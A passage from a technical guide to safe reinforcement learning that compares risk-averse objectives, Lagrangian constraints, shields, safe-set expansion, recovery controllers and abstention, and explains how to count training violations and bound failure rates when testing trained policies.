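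The risk-neutral agents took a detour because they had failed to find the route with the best average return, so the detour doesn't show that ordinary agents are cautious. The extra penalty makes the detour even harder to justify. On a standard-sized grid, it widens the edge route's advantage over the top row from 4 points to 30 in the training reward.

The November 2026 test kept the standard grid and also included a second method, entropic Q-learning. Paths under that method averaged 20.5 steps in the risk-averse setting and 15.5 in the risk-seeking one. Neither agent had therefore settled on the 13-step route, so the gap between them is weak evidence of caution.

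Another way to test risk aversion is to add noise to the reward. The May 2026 study did this in Lunar Lander by adding a random amount, averaging 0, to the reward on every step the craft spent in the right half of the view. The noise doesn't change the average return of any flight, so a risk-averse agent has a reason to keep left and a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either side. The test reveals a preference for less noise, but the agent may not have to give up any average return to act on it. The expectile agent kept left more often than the risk-neutral one and did better in its worst episodes. The CVaR agent also leaned left but scored slightly lower, even at a mild level of 90%. Both methods got worse at stricter levels, possibly because too much caution early on discourages exploration.

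For a stronger test on a small grid, the tester can calculate each sensible route's average return, fall rate and score at several risk levels before training, then check whether the agent changes routes at the predicted level. In the windy example, route A's CVaR is −22.4 at the 10% level and −14.9 at the 50% level, so the agent should take B at 10% and A at 50%. If it takes B at both, its caution comes from something other than the objective.

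### When a risk-averse agent heads for the hazard

Cacciamani and colleagues designed an objective for finance, where the timing of gains and losses matters. It penalizes volatility, which measures how unpredictable the reward is at each step, instead of the variance of the total reward. They show that a correct solution to this objective can be strange.

The test environment for the objective is a small grid with a goal worth +35 and hazards worth −35, both of which end the episode. All other steps give −1, an episode lasts at most 35 steps, and 8% of moves are random. A risk-averse agent is expected to take a longer route to the goal, farther from the hazards.

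Cacciamani and colleagues found that a strongly risk-averse agent walks straight into a hazard. Avoiding the hazards for the whole episode would usually return −35, and random moves could make the return worse. Entering a hazard immediately gives about the same return with less uncertainty. The penalty for failure is no larger than the total penalty for waiting until the time limit, and risk aversion exposes this flaw in the rewards. A larger penalty for failure would probably remove the incentive to enter a hazard.

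Like a risk-neutral agent, a moderately risk-averse agent goes through a narrow corridor between the hazards, but it then wastes two steps next to the goal. The goal is four moves away, and all four go as intended in only about 75% of episodes. If the agent went straight there, its reward on the fourth step would be +35 in most episodes and usually −1 in the rest. It can reach the goal by the sixth step in nearly every successful episode, so it waits until then and accepts a slightly lower return in exchange for more predictable timing.

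Cacciamani and colleagues calculated these policies exactly, so poor learning can't explain them. They also tried two other versions of the objective that penalize unexpectedly good rewards less. Both produced some longer, safer paths to the goal, but at certain settings the agent still made unnecessary moves before finishing. They suspect that a neural network trained in the usual way would miss the small gains from these moves, and would behave more sensibly only because it hadn't fully optimized its objective.

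## Limiting and counting failures during learning

A risk-averse objective affects which policy an agent should learn, but it doesn't limit how many accidents happen during learning. In the island navigation gridworld, for example, a robot breaks if it enters the water. Leike and colleagues wanted agents to stay out of the water from the first episode onward, so they provided the distance to the nearest water, counted in moves. They trained A2C and Rainbow for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process.

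A simple rule based on the distance signal could have kept the robot out of the water. Each move takes the robot one cell, so at a distance of 2 or more no single move can reach the water, and at a distance of 1 the robot can go back the way it came. Neither algorithm had a mechanism for using the signal. One remedy Leike and colleagues suggest is a separate fail-safe policy that overrides the agent whenever it is about to break the constraint.

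A million steps make at least 10,000 episodes here, so 100 failures would be a rate of 1% or less. Even at that rate, a robot that isn't waterproof would break at its first failure. The published count may also be too low, because Leike and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter of their 20 runs to reduce noise. This is reasonable for a learning curve, but it could remove the runs with the most failures.

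### A limit on cost and a price for exceeding it

Most learning algorithms can maximize only one quantity, but a constrained Markov decision process involves two: the average return J^R and the average cost J^C, which has a limit b. The Lagrangian method combines them with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J^R(π) − λ × [J^C(π) − b]

Learning then alternates between the policy and the multiplier:

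1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and measure the average cost.
2. Improve the policy, counting each unit of cost as a loss of λ units of reward.
3. Change the multiplier by a step size η times the excess cost, so that λ becomes λ + η × (measured cost − b), or 0 if that is negative.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". λ works like a failure penalty that adjusts automatically, so the designer doesn't have to calculate the right size beforehand.

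Suppose a tester wants an agent on the small Frozen Lake map to fall in at most 5% of episodes. Each fall has a cost of 1, the limit b is 0.05, the step size η is 1, and the multiplier λ has reached 2. If the agent falls 18 times in a batch of 100 episodes, λ rises to 2 + (0.18 − 0.05) = 2.13. The agent still does better by heading for the goal than by staying in the top row, and will until λ exceeds 14/3.

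Starting from λ = 0, that takes about 37 batches even if the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. The agent falls about 650 times in those 3,700 episodes, while a 5% limit would allow 185 falls. Afterwards λ stays near 14/3. The agent sets out in about 28% of batches and hides in the rest, so its long-run fall rate meets the 5% limit. But in the batches where it sets out, its fall rate is 17.6%, three and a half times the limit. A step size ten times as large would shorten the initial period to four batches, but the agent would still set out in about 28% of batches afterwards.

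Real policies change more gradually than this, but the delay remains. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the instability to a multiplier that lags behind the policy's behavior. The penalty is too small at first and then too large, so the policy alternates between violating the constraint and being too cautious.

The basic update resembles integral control because it adds up past errors. PID Lagrangian methods also respond to the current error and to how fast it is changing, which reduces the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and the basic and PID updates are special cases of it. These methods reduce violations, but they still adjust the Lagrange multiplier only after measuring the cost.

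*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared its own safe method with one that updates the policy and a multiplier together. Over 2,000 iterations and ten runs, the multiplier method broke a constraint in about two thirds of iterations. In the second half of training, it still met the constraints almost exactly on average, which it had been tuned to do. The safe method never broke a constraint, either with its current policy or with the variations it tried while exploring.

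A limit above zero also permits some violations by design. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the limit should be zero for serious harms, such as damage to an expensive robot, because any other figure is an arbitrary choice of acceptable risk. It reports that the violation an agent needs to make progress varies from about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 in tasks with a speed limit. A single limit for every task will therefore be too strict in some and too loose in others. With a zero limit, however, the basic Lagrangian update can raise λ but never lower it, because measured cost can't be negative. One bad early batch therefore permanently increases the penalty on later risks.

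### What an agent has to know in advance

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why an agent can't learn safely from its own experience alone. The agent has two actions, one with unlimited good consequences and one with unlimited bad ones, and no information about which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guessing.

No method can guarantee zero failures without prior knowledge or a safe fallback. Some algorithms acquire a fallback by accepting failures early. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent first estimates the environment and finds a safe policy. After this initial phase, every policy it runs is safe with high probability. Policies can break the limits during the phase, and the bound on the phase's length grows with the square of the number of states. A claim of "zero violation" may apply only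 after such a phase, so testers should check when the count of violations begins.

The kinds of prior knowledge are easiest to compare on a small grid:

| start | agent | unknown | goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | safe |

The agent can reach the goal in two steps through the unknown cell or in four along the bottom row. Its choice depends on what the designer has supplied.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What happens beside the unknown cell |
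|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian learning | A limit on average cost | The agent sooner or later tries the cell, and the price of harm rises if the cost is too high |
| Shield or action filter | A model or rule that identifies unsafe moves | The filter blocks the move if the rule forbids it, but a wrong map can let the agent through |
| Safe-set expansion | A safe start, a limit on how fast danger can change between cells, and where each move leads | The agent enters only if nearby measurements show the cell is safe and there is a safe way back |
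| Cautious starting policy | A policy that already meets the limit, and a reliable estimate of uncertainty | The agent enters if a pessimistic forecast fits the cost budget, and otherwise the cautious policy takes the bottom row |
| Recovery policy | A region to stay in, and a controller that can return to it | If the cell is outside the region, the controller takes over after the agent steps in, which is too late if it is a hole |
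| Asking or abstaining | A mentor who knows, or a harmless way to do nothing | The agent asks about the cell, or stays where it is |

The Lagrangian learner is the only one that can start with no information about the cell or a way to avoid it, and the only one that must enter the cell to learn about it.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if a model or rule marks it as unsafe. This can prevent every failure if the model is right. In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) try to learn the shield during training instead. Their method, KBSE, needs a definition of the unsafe states, such as a torso below a certain height, but no model of how the robot moves.

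KBSE learns a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. Let η be an upper limit on its value at the start, ν a lower limit on its value in the unsafe states, and c the most it can rise on average in one step. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

(η + cT) / ν

With η = 0.05, ν = 1 and c = 0.0005, the bound is 15% for 200 steps and 55% for 1,000. When an action seems likely to break the safety rule, KBSE fits a simple local model to recent moves and searches for the closest action that keeps the barrier's value at or below ν. Both the barrier and the local model come from the agent's own data, so early mistakes are likely.

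Majumdar and colleagues tested KBSE on seven control tasks. Four of them show how much the results varied:

| Task | Violations during training | Point in training by which 90% had happened | Guaranteed chance of staying safe | Average cost of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7% | 97.2% | 0 |
| Mountain car | 342 | 82% | 57.2% | 18.2 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 87.2% | 0 |
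| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 105,113 | 53% | 72.9% | 0 |

On Ant, KBSE's final policy had zero cost, while the four Lagrangian baselines' final policies had average costs between 50 and 412. Someone who looked only at the final test would choose KBSE as the safe method and miss that it broke the safety rule more than 100,000 times during training.

Majumdar and colleagues say that violations become much rarer late in training. This is true of the inverted pendulum and the humanoid, but not of the mountain car, where only 82% of violations had happened by the 90% point of training. At a constant rate, 90% would have happened by then.

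The study doesn't report training violations for the baselines because their formulations include no set probability of failure, but one can count entries into unsafe states for any method. Without that count, the study supports the claim that KBSE finds good final policies, but not that it explores more safely than the baselines.

### Expanding a safe set

Some hazards can be predicted from nearby measurements. For example, the ground usually gets steeper before it gets too steep, so a rover can learn something about the next cell by measuring the slope where it stands. Many algorithms make such predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a quantity at unvisited points along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The calculation slows as data accumulate because its running time grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

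*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The method was tested on a simulated rover crossing real Martian terrain data, where slopes above 29 degrees (a tangent of 0.554) count as unsafe. The algorithm assumes that steepness changes by at most 0.08 from one cell to the next.

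Suppose the rover is the agent on the small grid, and its measurements show that its own cell has a steepness of at most 0.45. The unknown cell can be no steeper than 0.53, so it is safe. A cell two steps away could reach 0.61, so the rover can't treat it as safe until it has measured the cell in between. Before adding a cell to the safe set, the algorithm also checks that the rover can get there from the current set and back again. It then sends the rover to the cell on the border of the set where its estimate is least certain, and repeats. Once the remaining uncertainty is small enough, the rover stops expanding the set and collects reward inside it.

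These precautions leave a lot of good ground unused. Averaging over neighboring cells adds an error allowance of 0.08 that more data can't remove. The rover can approve a neighboring cell only if its estimated steepness is at most about 0.39, or 21.5 degrees, well below the 29-degree limit.

| Result on the Mars terrain | Murali and colleagues' method | Gaussian-process baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states found | 1,979 | 674 |
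| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward after exploration | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 seconds | 10.73 seconds |

The saving in time is clear, but the count of safe states is hard to interpret. The paper describes a 40 by 40 grid and classes a sixth of its 1,600 cells as unsafe. That leaves about 1,330 safe cells, so 1,979 can't be the number of different safe cells on that grid. The difference of one violation against none is also slight and could easily be chance, and neither method had any violations on a synthetic 20 by 20 grid.

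The safety guarantee holds with high probability if its assumptions are correct. The most fragile assumption is that the ground changes no faster than 0.08, a value Murali and colleagues used for both Mars and their synthetic grid. If real ground can change faster, the rover may classify a cell as safe when it is too steep.

The method also assumes that the result of each rover move is known in advance. Both assumptions fail on Frozen Lake because a slip can carry the agent out of the safe set and the ice next to a hole looks like any other ice.

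### Starting from a cautious policy

A designer may already have a cautious policy that is safe but slow, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy.

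Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent beside the unknown cell has already incurred a cost of 10. If the forecast cost of stepping in is 18, the total is 28, which exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes the bottom row. After more experience, the forecast might fall to 12, which brings the total to 22 and lets the agent try the cell. The forecast falls because it includes an extra amount for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent's model improves.

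The agent does its riskier practice inside that model. A practice episode ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. This encourages the agent to look for a better route that stays within the budget.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs keeps its average cost within the budget. The proof requires a cautious policy that stays within the budget in every world the designer considers possible, known bounds on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and reliable uncertainty estimates. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. This worked well in the experiments, but the proof doesn't show that this estimate is reliable.

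Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with a cautious policy that came from a version of the task with different dynamics. They ran each method five times and recorded the largest cost at any point in training, which is a strict test because a single bad stretch counts against the method. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks and, in each one, performed at least as well as any other method that did so.

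They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulated result because the test included delays in the steering and motion tracking.

The guarantee covers only average cost, so the car may still touch a tire if the budget allows it. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states as future work. Learning a policy from recorded data can also involve hidden failures, because whoever collected the data may have had accidents.

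If an agent knows how far its fallback policy stays below the cost limit, it can use that margin to explore. Liaw and Plaut note that many theoretical methods rely on this margin and on a cap on how bad a single step can be. For example, suppose the fallback averages a cost of 10 per episode, the limit on average cost is 25, and no episode can cost more than 160. The agent can then try anything in one episode out of ten, because its average cost is at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 160 = 25, though any one of those exploratory episodes may still cost as much as 160.

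### Recovery policies and the falls they move elsewhere

A recovery policy intervenes later than a shield does. The agent acts freely inside a region the designer considers safe, and a separate controller takes over when the agent leaves it. The region has to end some distance before the hazard so that the controller has room to avoid it.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains walking robots, for which a failure is a fall. A recovery controller takes over when the robot leaves a safe range of heights and tilts around the upright pose. This range starts small and grows during training, so the controller steps in less often over time. SafeExplorer leaves the controller's actions out of the usual policy update, because otherwise the agent would learn from them as if they were its own. The agent imitates them only when the recovery succeeded.

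The study used three simulated robots, with ten runs for each method. It compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO and with two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The last row of the table adds the falls from training the recovery controller, estimated from the ratios that Daneshmand and colleagues give.

| Average falls during training | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
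|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, with recovery training | About 180 | About 19,000 | About 6,200 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with PPO, or by 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 when falls during recovery training are included. The larger factors apply to a real robot if the recovery controller already exists or learns in a simulator, and only the later training happens on the robot. If every fall counts, SafeExplorer had about half as many falls as PPO on Ant, and nearly all of them happened before the main training began.

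On HalfCheetah, the constrained methods did about as well as SafeExplorer without a recovery controller, though they earned less reward. On Ant, CPO had about as many falls as SafeExplorer and less than half the reward. CPO did worst on Go1, where it ended with 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times its limit. It also fell more often during training there than PPO, which had no limit.

The number of falls depends heavily on the quality of the recovery controller. On Ant, the controller succeeded in 70% to 91% of attempts, compared with at least 97% on the other two robots. Two older learning methods that used the same controller led to more falls on Ant than PPO did without a controller. On another robot, Walker2D, inadequate controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before using it in training.

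They also expect the controller to stay on after training, so anyone evaluating the trained policy needs to know whether the controller was on when the score was measured.

### Asking for help or doing nothing

The remaining option is to leave unfamiliar situations alone. An agent can ask a human mentor about the unknown cell, but the mentor has to be available and know the answer. Liaw and Plaut study an agent with no mentor that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing earns a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The agent knows that committing works in familiar situations and that the outcome changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

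They prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits on its first try can have an infinite expected loss. But caution can't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and committing earns either 1 in every round or −999 in every round. Abstaining throughout gives up 1,000 in the good case, while trying once loses 999 in the bad case. An agent that always abstains also never finds out which case it is in, because it doesn't see what committing would have earned.

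The algorithm commits only in situations that are familiar enough, and stops committing where the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. This keeps mistakes to a tolerable size but doesn't eliminate them. The guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features describing a situation grows, so it is most useful when there are only a few.

A benchmark has to offer a harmless way to abstain for any of this to apply, as Frozen Lake does and Lunar Lander doesn't.

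### Measuring violations over a whole training run

A single total can hide large differences in how failures happen. The table compares three learners with a cost limit of 25, each trained for ten equal periods. Costs are averages per episode.

| Learner | Cost in each period | Sum of the ten costs | Average overshoot, as a share of the limit | Longest run over the limit | Worst period | Final cost |
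|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to correct | 45 four times, then 20 | 300 | 0.32 | 4 periods | 45 | 20 |
| Oscillating | 45 and 20 in turn four times, then 20 | 300 | 0.32 | 1 period | 45 | 20 |
| One bad spell | 105 once, then 20 | 285 | 0.32 | 1 period | 105 | 20 |

The final cost is the same for all three and gives no information about training. The summed cost approximates total violations, which matter most when each violation does separate damage. It also includes harm within the limit, whereas overshoot counts only the excess. The longest unbroken stretch over the limit shows how long an operator would have had to watch unsafe behavior, and it distinguishes a slow multiplier from an oscillating one. The cost in the worst period matters when a single large breach is unacceptable.

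These figures should come from the actions the agent actually took. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the worst result for its current policies separately from the worst result for the exploratory variations, because a learner whose current policy is safe may still cause harm while trying out changes to it.

Tomilin and colleagues measured overshoot in the robot tasks of CRAX. They averaged the excess cost over training, counting periods within the limit as zero, and divided the result by the limit. A value of 0 means that the method never exceeded the limit, and 1 means that the average excess equaled the limit. They applied this measure to four methods: PPO-Lagrangian; its PID version; P3O, which raises a penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit; and FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can change the policy.

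In Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to run without speeding, all four methods met the cost limit of 25 at the end of training, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it earlier. P3O exceeded it by an average of more than 25. Training lasted 500 million steps, so if episodes last up to 1,000 steps, P3O accumulated more than 12 million units of excess cost that don't appear in its final score.

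P3O also learned fastest on average across the eight tasks, so ranking the methods by speed would put the one with the most overshoot first. In every task where plain PPO-Lagrangian or its PID version exceeded the limit, the PID version did so by less, although their final results were similar. All four methods had noticeable violations in two navigation tasks. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behavior is unsafe before it can avoid it.

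FOCOPS may look like the safe choice for Humanoid Velocity because it barely learned the task. A robot that never learns to run fast has few chances to exceed the speed limit. Violation counts therefore need to be reported with a measure of learning progress. Daneshmand and colleagues count the falls before an agent first reaches a given reward and holds it. They also report how many runs never do so, so a method can't score well by failing to learn.

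The ranking of methods can depend on the chosen reward level. On HalfCheetah, at the lowest level in the study, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all ten runs, typically after one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine runs, after about eight falls. At the higher levels, no method both succeeded more often than SafeExplorer and had fewer falls.

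## Testing the trained policy: enough episodes and changed conditions

A count of failures during learning covers many policies, because the agent keeps changing. The final test covers only the policy that training leaves behind. A tester can carry it out in five steps:

1. Stop all learning and run the policy with exploration off. If the agent will act with some randomness in use, run it that way too.
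2. Report the shares of episodes that end in success, in a hazard and in a timeout, along with the average return and the average of the worst returns.
3. Calculate these figures exactly if the environment is small. Otherwise, choose the number of episodes according to the failure rate the test has to rule out.
4. Test the policy from every training run, including the bad ones.
5. Search for failures on purpose, then change the environment and test again.

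On the small Frozen Lake map without a time limit, the best policy falls in 17.6% of episodes, but the same policy falls in 58% if the agent explores with ε = 0.1. In most cells the policy aims directly away from a hole, and a random move can make the agent fall in.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) reports an even larger gap. It compares agents that draw each action at random from learned probabilities with versions that always take the most likely action. In a model of the arcade game Crazy Climber, the probability of an eventual collision was 1 with random draws and 0 without them. In two other games, the tested probabilities were the same either way.

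### Calculating the failure rate exactly

Sampling is unnecessary on a small grid if the tester has the transition table, which lists where each action can lead and with what probability. Once the policy is fixed, the chance f(s) of eventually reaching a hazard from state s satisfies

f(s) = sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, π(s)) × f(s′)

with f = 1 in every hazard and f = 0 at the goal. This gives one linear equation per state. States from which the agent can never finish also need f = 0, or the equations have no unique solution. If the policy is random, the tester averages the transition probabilities over its actions.

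If episodes have a time limit, the tester instead puts a probability of 1 on the start cell, uses the transition table to spread it across the cells once per step, and adds up the probability that reaches the holes and the probability that reaches the goal. The probability left on the other cells after the last step is the timeout rate. The results table covers three policies on the small slippery map, which has a 100-step limit.

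| Policy | Goal | Hole | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for unlimited time | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| Shortest route, as learned on ice without slip | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Always "up" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the default rewards, a policy that never timed out and fell in 26% of episodes would have the same average return as the best policy, 0.74.

Model checkers are programs that automate these calculations for larger environments. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) connected a model checker, Storm, to trained neural networks. Their tool begins at the start state, gets the network's action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats. They trained a network on Frozen Lake for 100,000 episodes and found that it had a 0.18 chance of falling, always from the cell between two holes, just like the best policy.

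Checking one policy takes less memory than solving the whole environment, because the tool can ignore actions the policy never takes. On a 10 by 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the full model had about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Fixing the policy reduced the model to about 29 million transitions, which took 52 minutes to build, but a 12 by 12 grid was still too large.

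Model checking gives exact results only for the model it checks. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports the best possible success rate on Frozen Lake as 0.822, slightly below the true value of 14/17, or about 0.824, because its model sets the chance of moving as intended at 0.33 instead of one third. This error is harmless, but putting a hole in the wrong position would not be.

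Gross also shows that counting correct actions is a poor substitute for calculating the failure rate. Language models wrote the weights of small networks that had to drive a taxi through two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met this requirement with probability 0. In a version of the task without the fuel rule, two networks chose an optimal action in 39% of states yet always finished both jobs, because their mistakes didn't affect the outcome from the start state.

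### How many episodes are enough

Many environments are too large for an exact calculation, so the tester has to run episodes and count. Suppose n independent episodes produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

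p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n episodes all pass without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred clean episodes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a bound of one in a million needs about three million clean episodes. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. The tester has to choose n in advance, because even an unsafe policy can eventually produce a hundred clean episodes in a row if the count restarts after each failure.

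The episodes also have to differ in ways that can affect the outcome. In Cliff Walking without slip, a policy that has stopped exploring takes the same path every time, so a hundred episodes provide no more information than one. Varying the starting layout or adding slips can make the episodes differ, but the bound then applies only to the range of layouts and slips tested.

Measuring an average score accurately also takes many episodes. The best Frozen Lake policy succeeds in 74% of episodes, but in a test of 100 episodes its score can easily be anywhere from 65% to 83%. With 1,000 episodes, the range narrows to about 71% to 77%. Estimates of the worst returns are even less reliable, because the worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five.

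In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how easily an ordinary test can miss a rare failure. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, which took just under 300,000 episodes. The trained agent typically fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test as long as the training would have about a 7% chance of including no falls, and a test of 1,000 episodes would include none about 99% of the time.

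### Differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same code can produce very different policies, because they start with different random weights and explore differently. Measuring how much the runs differ requires training again, not just running more episodes with one policy.

The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to training runs, although 3/n is too rough when n is small. If five training runs all produce safe policies, as many as 45% of runs could still produce unsafe ones. After 20 safe runs, the upper bound is 14%.

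Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of runs because A2C was unstable and its policy occasionally stopped varying its actions. Dropping those runs defeats the purpose of a safety test, because a run that goes wrong is one of the risks a user faces.

Suppose 16 of 20 trained policies fall in 1% of episodes and the other four fall in 40%. The average failure rate is 8.8%. Leaving out the five worst policies lowers it to 1%, even though a single training run has a one-in-five chance of producing a policy that falls in 40% of episodes.

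Reporting only the best run has the same effect. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) trained a small language model on the game Snake in eight separate runs. The best run scored 0.45, but the average was −1.49. They report both figures and describe the variation as a weakness of the method.

An average over runs can also differ from the result of every individual policy. Gross checked whether taxi networks written for two jobs could complete three. Two language models had each written three networks, and the average probability of success was 0.667 for both models. For each model, two networks always completed the third job and the other never did. A plot with one point per run would show this split.

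### Searching for failures on purpose

When failures are rare, random test episodes seldom reveal them, so Uesato and colleagues select episodes that are more likely to end in failure. They train a network to predict failure from an episode's starting conditions, using records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. The tester then draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

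They tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated car, which fails if it hits a wall. The starting conditions were the humanoid's initial pose and the shape of the car's track. The table gives the median number of episodes, over five agents, needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
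|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

A search that deliberately favors bad conditions finds failures quickly, but estimating how often they normally happen requires a correction called importance sampling. Suppose 1% of starting poses are risky and lead to a fall in one episode out of ten, while the others never do. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random episodes would produce about one fall. If the tester instead starts half of the 1,000 episodes from risky poses, about 50 will end in a fall. Risky poses are then 50 times as common as in random testing, so each fall counts as one fiftieth. The estimate is again 0.1%, but it is now based on about 50 falls instead of one.

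The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may steer testing away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also tried repeating the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. This is easy to set up and often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those cases.

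The search can also help in choosing between policies. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never fell in the random tests, so those tests couldn't rank those 36. Guided sampling selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

On a small grid, the search can cover every starting cell, because the exact calculation gives a failure rate for each one. Under the best Frozen Lake policy, the worst start is the cell between two holes, and 47% of episodes that start there end in a fall.

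### Changing the conditions

These results apply to the conditions tested. To see how well they hold under other conditions, the tester can vary the starting cell, the amount of slip, and the position and appearance of the hazards. The Farama Foundation's current Frozen Lake has settings for all of these except appearance. One sets the probability of moving as intended, and another accepts a custom or randomly generated map.

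A policy that works well at one level of slip can fail when the slip is raised or lowered. An agent that has learned the shortest route on ice without slip always reaches the goal there, but falls in 96% of episodes with the standard slip. The best policy for slippery ice never falls when the slip is turned off, but it never reaches the goal either. It pushes left at the start and relies on slipping to move from there, so without slip every episode times out. A test for robustness therefore has to specify the range of slip that the agent should handle.

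An agent that knows where the holes are can still fail if it ignores slip. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* includes a planner that has the full map of a large lake and follows the shortest clear path, which passes close to the corners of the holes. When each push had a 30% chance of going 90 degrees off course, the planner never reached the goal. An agent that first copied the planner and then trained with PPO ended up following a route into a hole.

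Moving the holes in Frozen Lake is rarely a fair test, because the agent observes only the number of its cell. It can't tell that a hole has moved, so it can avoid the hole only by luck. A test with moved hazards needs an environment where the agent can observe them, such as a MiniGrid room or the lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

In lava world, an agent that observes the whole grid has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava. Reaching the goal gives 50 points, and each step subtracts 1. In 2017, Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C on one map for a million steps, then tested them with the bridge moved up or down by one cell. The average return on the new maps was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

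The averages don't show how many agents behaved each way. It's also somewhat unclear which runs they include, because the paper describes them as averages over all seeds but also removes the worst quarter of its runs. Either way, both algorithms clearly failed the test.

More recent agents can adapt to a new map without further training. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) describes a network that works out a policy from the experience in its input. It found strong policies on Frozen Lake from very little data, and the paper reports that it generalized to unseen scenarios. But its performance dropped sharply when K, a setting fixed at 20 during training, was far from that value.

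### Memorizing a route or avoiding lava

Lava world's training map never changes, so the agent's position alone determines the best move. A network could earn the highest possible return without using the lava cells in its input. Training therefore doesn't require the network to learn to recognize lava, and a perfect score on the same map can't show whether it has.

Leike and colleagues describe two good solutions. The agent can detect the lava and steer around it, or it can follow the route that stays farthest from the lava on the training map. The second solution still works after small shifts even if the agent doesn't detect them, so it is useful but easy to mistake for the first. The table shows the expected behavior of an agent that has memorized a short route, one that has memorized a route far from the lava, and one that avoids the lava it sees.

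| Test map | Short memorized route | Wide memorized route | Avoids visible lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
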